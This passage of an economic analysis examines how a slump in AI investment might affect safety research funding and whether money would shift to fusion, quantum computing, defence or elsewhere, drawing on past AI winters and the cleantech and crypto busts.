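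Governments might replace some of the lost money, especially if they saw AI as a contest between the United States and China. The American government set a precedent in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. But when OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for AI borrowing that November, she soon withdrew the idea, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. Public debt and interest rates are high, so governments would probably protect chip factories and military projects before they rescued developers' shareholders.

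The loop GO-Science described, in which slower progress drives away money and less money slows progress, therefore looks real but weak. Each round of cuts removes some growth, but the remaining efficiency gains are large enough to produce new models that might win investors back. The loop would be much stronger if progress in algorithms depended almost entirely on larger experiments, or if cuts bankrupted the few companies that can run them.

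### Money for safety research

A market fall would also affect AI safety research, because much of its funding comes from people and companies whose wealth is in technology shares. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder in the field, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, and the value of those gifts depends on the company's valuation.

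The field has lost a major funder this way before. The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

Safety teams inside the companies are not secure even in good times. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that share. A company at risk of failing would have even more reason to cut work that brings in no revenue and to release models before it had finished testing them.

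A slowdown would still give safety researchers more time to study each generation of models before the next arrived, and cheaper chips would let universities run experiments that only developers can afford now. These benefits would be greatest if safety funding fell less than AI funding as a whole. Charities and governments could help by setting aside money in advance, because grants tied to current share prices would shrink just when laid-off engineers and idle chips were easiest to get.

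## Where investors' money might go instead

In the last step of the forecast, investors who lose patience with AI put their money into another technology. In GO-Science's "AI Disappoints" scenario, they turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. For that to happen, investors must still have money after AI disappoints and be willing to back another risky technology so soon.

Part of the money would be lost. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share in an AI company and sells it for $40 after bad news. The investor now has $40 to spend elsewhere, but the buyer has $40 less, so together they have no more cash for other investments, such as fusion. The other $60 is a loss in value that nobody receives. A stall can redirect new investment, such as money that a venture fund would have put into a funding round or that a company would have spent on a data centre.

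### The AI winters

By the early 1970s, the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain, had doubts about AI and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. His survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He approved of work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little reason to pay for the robot research that was supposed to connect them. One of his objections was the combinatorial explosion. If a program that proves theorems has ten options at each step, each extra step in a proof multiplies the searching by ten, which soon cancels out any gain from a faster computer.

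Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), a short history by the Royal Society's archivist. Research continued on a smaller scale, and the next major programme followed a review in 1982. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report from the start, so the council probably had doubts before the report gave it grounds to act. No rival technology took the money. The council had funded AI from its computer science budget, so the money it refused AI groups was presumably available for other research.

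In the United States, most of the money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and much of the change there was from one kind of AI research to another. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to research of direct military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but the agency wanted quicker and more practical results. After Lighthill's report and a similar American review, it moved money out of robotics. It also closed a speech-understanding project that the former DARPA official J. C. R. Licklider believed had met its main objectives but lacked an impressive demonstration.

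The second AI winter began in industry. In the 1980s many companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Some ran them on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. A small change in how work was done could make the programs' rules out of date. Meanwhile, Sun Microsystems and others were selling cheaper general-purpose workstations.

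Product revenue at Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, according to *Symbolics*, a case study from MIT's course materials. Teknowledge, which sold tools for building expert systems, cut 60 of its 200 employees after losing $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million in one quarter, Tech Monitor reported. Customers switched to a cheaper rival computer, but the switch had nothing to do with leaving AI for another field.

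Government funding fell later. The National Research Council puts federal funding for AI research at $106 million in 1984, $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, still rising while the industry shrank. DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. In high-performance computing, the emphasis moved from AI to problems such as weather modelling and scientific visualisation.

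In 1982, Japan's government set out to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that could reason with stored knowledge. It spent ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). The project built working machines, including one with 512 processors (IPSJ Computer Museum, *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*). But by the time it ended in 1992, the computer industry had gone in another direction and did not want the technology. According to a New York Times report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the government was offering the software free to anyone, even foreigners. The ministry's next computing project was already getting under way, so here too public money stayed in computing.

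These precedents are a poor guide to the scale of what could happen now. The four largest AI spenders plan to invest roughly a thousand times as much in 2026, adjusted for inflation, as the American government spent on AI research in 1988. They also answer to shareholders, who can move money far more freely than a research council can.

### Clean technology and crypto

The clean-technology boom is a closer parallel to private money leaving a fashionable technology. American venture funds put over $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). The best-known failure was Solyndra, which made solar panels without silicon. Its plan made sense when silicon was scarce, but the price of solar-grade silicon fell by about 90% between 2008 and 2011, and Chinese manufacturers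 sold large volumes of cheap conventional panels. Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011, owing the American government more than $500 million. Cheap natural gas hurt many of the other start-ups.

Investors took several years to leave solar power because funds kept supporting companies they already owned. They lost more than $12 billion. Venture funds put much of their new money into software, which needs less capital and can reach customers within months. American software start-ups raised about $20 billion in 2014, roughly four times as much as in 2008. Smartphones and cloud computing would have attracted much of that money anyway, so not all of it came from solar power.

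Gaddy and colleagues found that the worst returns came from companies developing new hardware, materials or chemical processes. Fusion and quantum computing companies fit this description. A fund that had just lost money on AI data centres might well prefer a software business that did not depend on AI, if it could find one.

Solar power did very well after the venture funds gave up on it. Manufacturers, banks and governments paid for the factories and solar farms, and panel prices fell by about 90% over the 2010s. AI could also keep spreading after a crash that ruined many of its early investors.

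The crypto crash of 2022 looks like a better example of money moving directly from one technology to another. The TerraUSD stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth a dollar, collapsed in May, and the exchange FTX failed in November. Venture investment in crypto companies fell from about $30 billion in 2022 to about $10 billion in 2023. Over the same period, private investment in generative AI rose by almost the same amount, from about $3 billion to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

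Generative AI investment rose in 2023 while total venture funding fell, but that was mostly a coincidence. The largest AI investment that year was Microsoft's in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, and Microsoft earned that money selling software. Venture funding worldwide fell by more than a third, or over $150 billion, which was several times the increase in generative AI investment. Interest rates had risen from almost nothing to more than 5%, so investors could earn a decent return without taking risks. American money-market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt, grew by more than $1 trillion that year.

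Some resources did move directly from crypto to AI. CoreWeave first used graphics chips to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then turned to renting out computing power for AI. When Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining in September 2022, other owners of such chips also had reason to look for new customers. Some crypto money had reached AI before the crash, when FTX bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares. After FTX failed, its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the profits went to FTX's creditors.

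### What fusion has raised

Fusion releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in any year of the Fusion Industry Association's survey, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). That brought the total to $14.24 billion. A year earlier, World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) reported $2.64 billion for the year and $9.77 billion in total, including some public money.

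Another count of private fusion funding is higher because it covers more companies. It had already reached €13 billion (about $15.2 billion) across 77 companies by September 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025). More than half of that money was in the United States.

Fusion's main scientific milestone came from a government laboratory, the National Ignition Facility in California. In December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the pellet released only about 1% as much energy as they used. The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026) reported in June that no private company had reached breakeven, the point where a reaction releases more energy than it takes in. Commonwealth Fusion Systems,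 which has raised about $3 billion, said its SPARC demonstration reactor was about 75% complete.

In the industry survey, 71% of companies expected a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Even if they are right, an investor who left AI in 2028 would probably wait years for a return.

### What quantum computing has raised

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and could solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. *Bit by Qubit* (Zabelin and Allaway, 2026), a report from the data company PitchBook, states that venture funds invested $3.9 billion in quantum computing in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, and another $1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investment weakened early in the second quarter. On 4 June the quantum computer maker Quantinuum listed its shares and raised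 $1.7 billion.

McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* (2026) gives a much larger total of $12.6 billion for 2025, up from about $2 billion. That figure covers all quantum technology and includes companies that raised money on the stock market. The increase came almost entirely from private investors, and the share from public funding fell from a third to 3%.

Advances in error correction attracted this money to quantum computing. Qubits lose their information easily, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit whose errors can be detected and corrected. This helps only if adding qubits removes more errors than it introduces. Google showed in December 2024 that it could meet this condition. Each time its researchers enlarged the grid of physical qubits by one step, the logical qubit's error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14, reaching 0.143% per round of correction with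 101 physical qubits.

Another ten steps would divide the error rate by 2.14^10, or about 2,000, bringing it below one in a million. Google estimated that this would take 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. The European Union hopes to have 100 error-corrected qubits by 2030, which would require almost 146,000 physical qubits at Google's ratio. Google's chip in the experiment had 105 physical qubits. Better hardware could greatly reduce the number needed, and other designs need fewer, but useful machines still require a lot of engineering.

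### How little they could absorb

The table compares these sums with the roughly $730 billion that the four largest AI spenders plan to invest in 2026, though not all of it in AI.

| Technology | Latest yearly figure | Share of $730 billion | Total to date | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | $4.5 billion | 0.6% | $14.2 billion | 2.0% |
| Quantum computing, venture funds only | $3.9 billion | 0.5% | $11 billion since 2016 | 1.5% |
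| Quantum technology, wider count | $12.6 billion | 1.7% | – | – |

All the money private fusion companies have ever raised equals 2% of what these four companies invest in a year. If the four cut their spending by a tenth and that money went to fusion and quantum start-ups, annual funding for those start-ups would rise nearly tenfold, from $8.4 billion to over $81 billion.

Fusion companies would welcome money diverted from AI, since they named funding as their main short-term problem. Their longer-term problems include finding materials that can withstand neutron bombardment and breeding enough tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel. Extra funding would pay for more test facilities, but materials would still need years of exposure to neutrons before anyone knew whether they last.

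Quantum funding is also concentrated in a few companies. PsiQuantum and Quantinuum raised nearly half of the sector's venture money in 2025 in two deals, according to Zabelin and Allaway. The youngest companies raised $94 million, only slightly more than the $86 million raised the year before. If investors put in tens of billions of dollars more, most of it would probably push up the share prices of the same few companies.

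One per cent of the four companies' spending is $7.3 billion, more than fusion has ever raised in a year. Fusion could therefore see a sudden rush of investors and several new reactors, as in GO-Science's scenario, while receiving almost none of the money that left AI.

### Technologies that would suffer with AI

When investors turn against AI, technologies that are substitutes for it gain, while those that complement it lose. Many of the technologies investors might turn to are at least partly complements, because AI companies are their customers, owners or suppliers.

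Fusion has all of these ties except the last. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from Helion Energy, and Google from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, largely because data centres need so much power. Nvidia and Google joined Commonwealth's $863 million funding round in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI put $375 million into Helion in 2021. If data centres needed less electricity, Microsoft and Google would be less eager to buy fusion power, and some of the investors would be poorer. But clean power would still be needed, and a fusion plant could sell to anyone on the grid.

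On the worst day of the DeepSeek scare, shares in Constellation Energy, the largest owner of American nuclear plants, fell by about 21%, and shares in Vistra, another power company, fell by about 28%, compared with 17% for Nvidia. The power companies fell further because their shares had risen on hopes of selling to data centres. A slump would probably hurt plans for new gas plants and small nuclear reactors in the same way.

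Quantum computing is a more plausible substitute, since its machines do a different job and few data centres need them yet, but its investors overlap with AI's. Zabelin and Allaway rank Nvidia among the top five quantum investors by the value of the deals they joined. They also report that QTUM, the most heavily traded quantum fund, grew from $1 billion to $5.8 billion in assets between January 2025 and June 2026 and holds shares in chip companies such as Micron and Marvell. Someone who sold AI shares to buy QTUM would therefore be buying some of them back.

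Shares in specialised quantum companies have also tended to move two and a half to three times as far as the American market as a whole. If that continued, a 20% fall in the market would come with a 50% to 60% fall in quantum shares. The pattern could break if quantum companies had good news of their own. But in January 2025 several of them lost about 40% in a day because Nvidia's chief executive said that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away.

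Robotics and drug discovery both rely on AI, so the effect of an AI slump on them would depend on its cause. A company building household robots needs models that can understand a room and plan a task, and many of its investors are betting that those models will improve. If models stopped improving, the robots would too, and robotics companies would struggle to raise money. If cheap competition ruined the leading AI developers instead, robotics companies could buy the same models for less and might do well. A drug company would be less affected in either case, because most of the cost of a new drug comes from laboratory work and clinical trials.

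Businesses that compete with AI for supplies would gain from a slump in AI investment, even without attracting new investors. Data centres have bought so many memory chips and gas turbines that other customers have had to pay more or wait. A slump would make phones cheaper to produce and let ordinary power companies get turbines sooner.

### Whether AI took money from other fields

If AI's rise drew money away from other technologies, a stall might send that money back. The evidence that it did so is mixed. The data company Crunchbase put worldwide venture funding at $304 billion in 2023 and $314 billion in 2024. Funding for AI companies rose from about $56 billion to just over $100 billion, so funding for all other companies fell by about 14%, from roughly $248 billion to $214 billion.

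Some of that drop may be money that funds put into AI instead of other start-ups. But higher interest rates had also made all risky investments less attractive, and many companies that raised money easily in 2021 had since failed to grow. AI may have been an exception to a weak market that it did not cause.

Fusion and quantum computing have attracted more investment during the AI boom. Fusion companies raised nearly five times as much in the year to July 2026 as they had two years earlier. Venture investment in quantum computing nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, while AI funding also surged. Zabelin and Allaway believe that quantum computing "has ridden the coattails of the AI hype", which brought it to the attention of ordinary investors. People who have made money on one difficult technology may be more willing to try another. If so, those who had just lost money on AI would be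 more cautious, and fusion and quantum computing would have to attract investment through their own results.

### Who would move the money

Venture funds are the investors most likely to do what the forecast describes. A fund usually runs for about ten years. Its backers, such as pension funds and universities, promise money at the start and hand it over as the fund finds companies to invest in. If a fund's managers lost interest in AI, they could put the remaining money into fusion or quantum start-ups, provided their agreement with the backers allowed it.

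After a crash, a venture fund can rarely sell its stakes in AI start-ups for much, so the money it had already invested would be stuck. Its backers would also hesitate to pay into the next fund. When the dot-com boom ended, American venture investment fell by almost four fifths in two years, from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $22 billion in 2002, and no other technology received the difference. Investing in start-ups based on new science would also take patience, since they typically take 10 to 15 years to reach a sale or stock-market listing, according to Zabelin and Allaway, which is longer than most funds last.

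The large technology companies control far more money and have different choices. If the four biggest spenders cut their investment by 30%, or $219 billion, they could borrow that much less and have nothing left over for another technology, because the big cloud companies are likely to sell about $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. If the four cut by 60%, or $438 billion, and stopped selling these bonds, they would have about $133 billion to spare, provided their revenue held up.

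Technology companies would probably return a good part of the money they stopped spending on AI to shareholders. Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. In February 2023 Meta lowered its planned capital expenditure for the year by about $4 billion and authorised another $40 billion of share buybacks, in which a company uses its cash to buy its own shares. It kept investing in virtual reality, and the division lost another $16 billion that year. A technology company that has lost confidence in one big bet is under pressure to restrain its spending, so it is unlikely to make an equally big bet on fusion.

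When a company buys back its shares, the shareholders who sell decide where the money goes next. Many are pension funds or index funds, which would buy other listed shares. That raises the price of those shares, but the companies get no new money unless they issue more shares. Insurers and pension funds that would have lent to data-centre builders would look for other safe bonds, perhaps from governments, railways or water companies. Few of them could put the same money into a start-up with no revenue, because their rules limit how much risk they can take.

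Governments would move money for other reasons. Zabelin and Allaway put government commitments to quantum technology at more than $60 billion, about what the four companies invest in a month. Many of these programmes will run for years whatever happens to AI. China's latest five-year plan, adopted in early 2026, ranks quantum technology first among future industries, ahead of AI. A government disappointed with AI could spend more on quantum technology, but the record of DARPA and Japan's ministry suggests officials would first try a different kind of AI or computing research.

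Defence is one of the few sectors large enough to absorb the money. Governments worldwide spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and in 2025 NATO members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national output by 2035. Private investors can buy shares in arms makers or back defence start-ups, but many of these start-ups sell drones and software that depend on AI. Governments pay for most other defence spending with taxes and borrowing, so investors who moved from AI shares into newly issued government bonds would help to fund it, whether or not they intended to.
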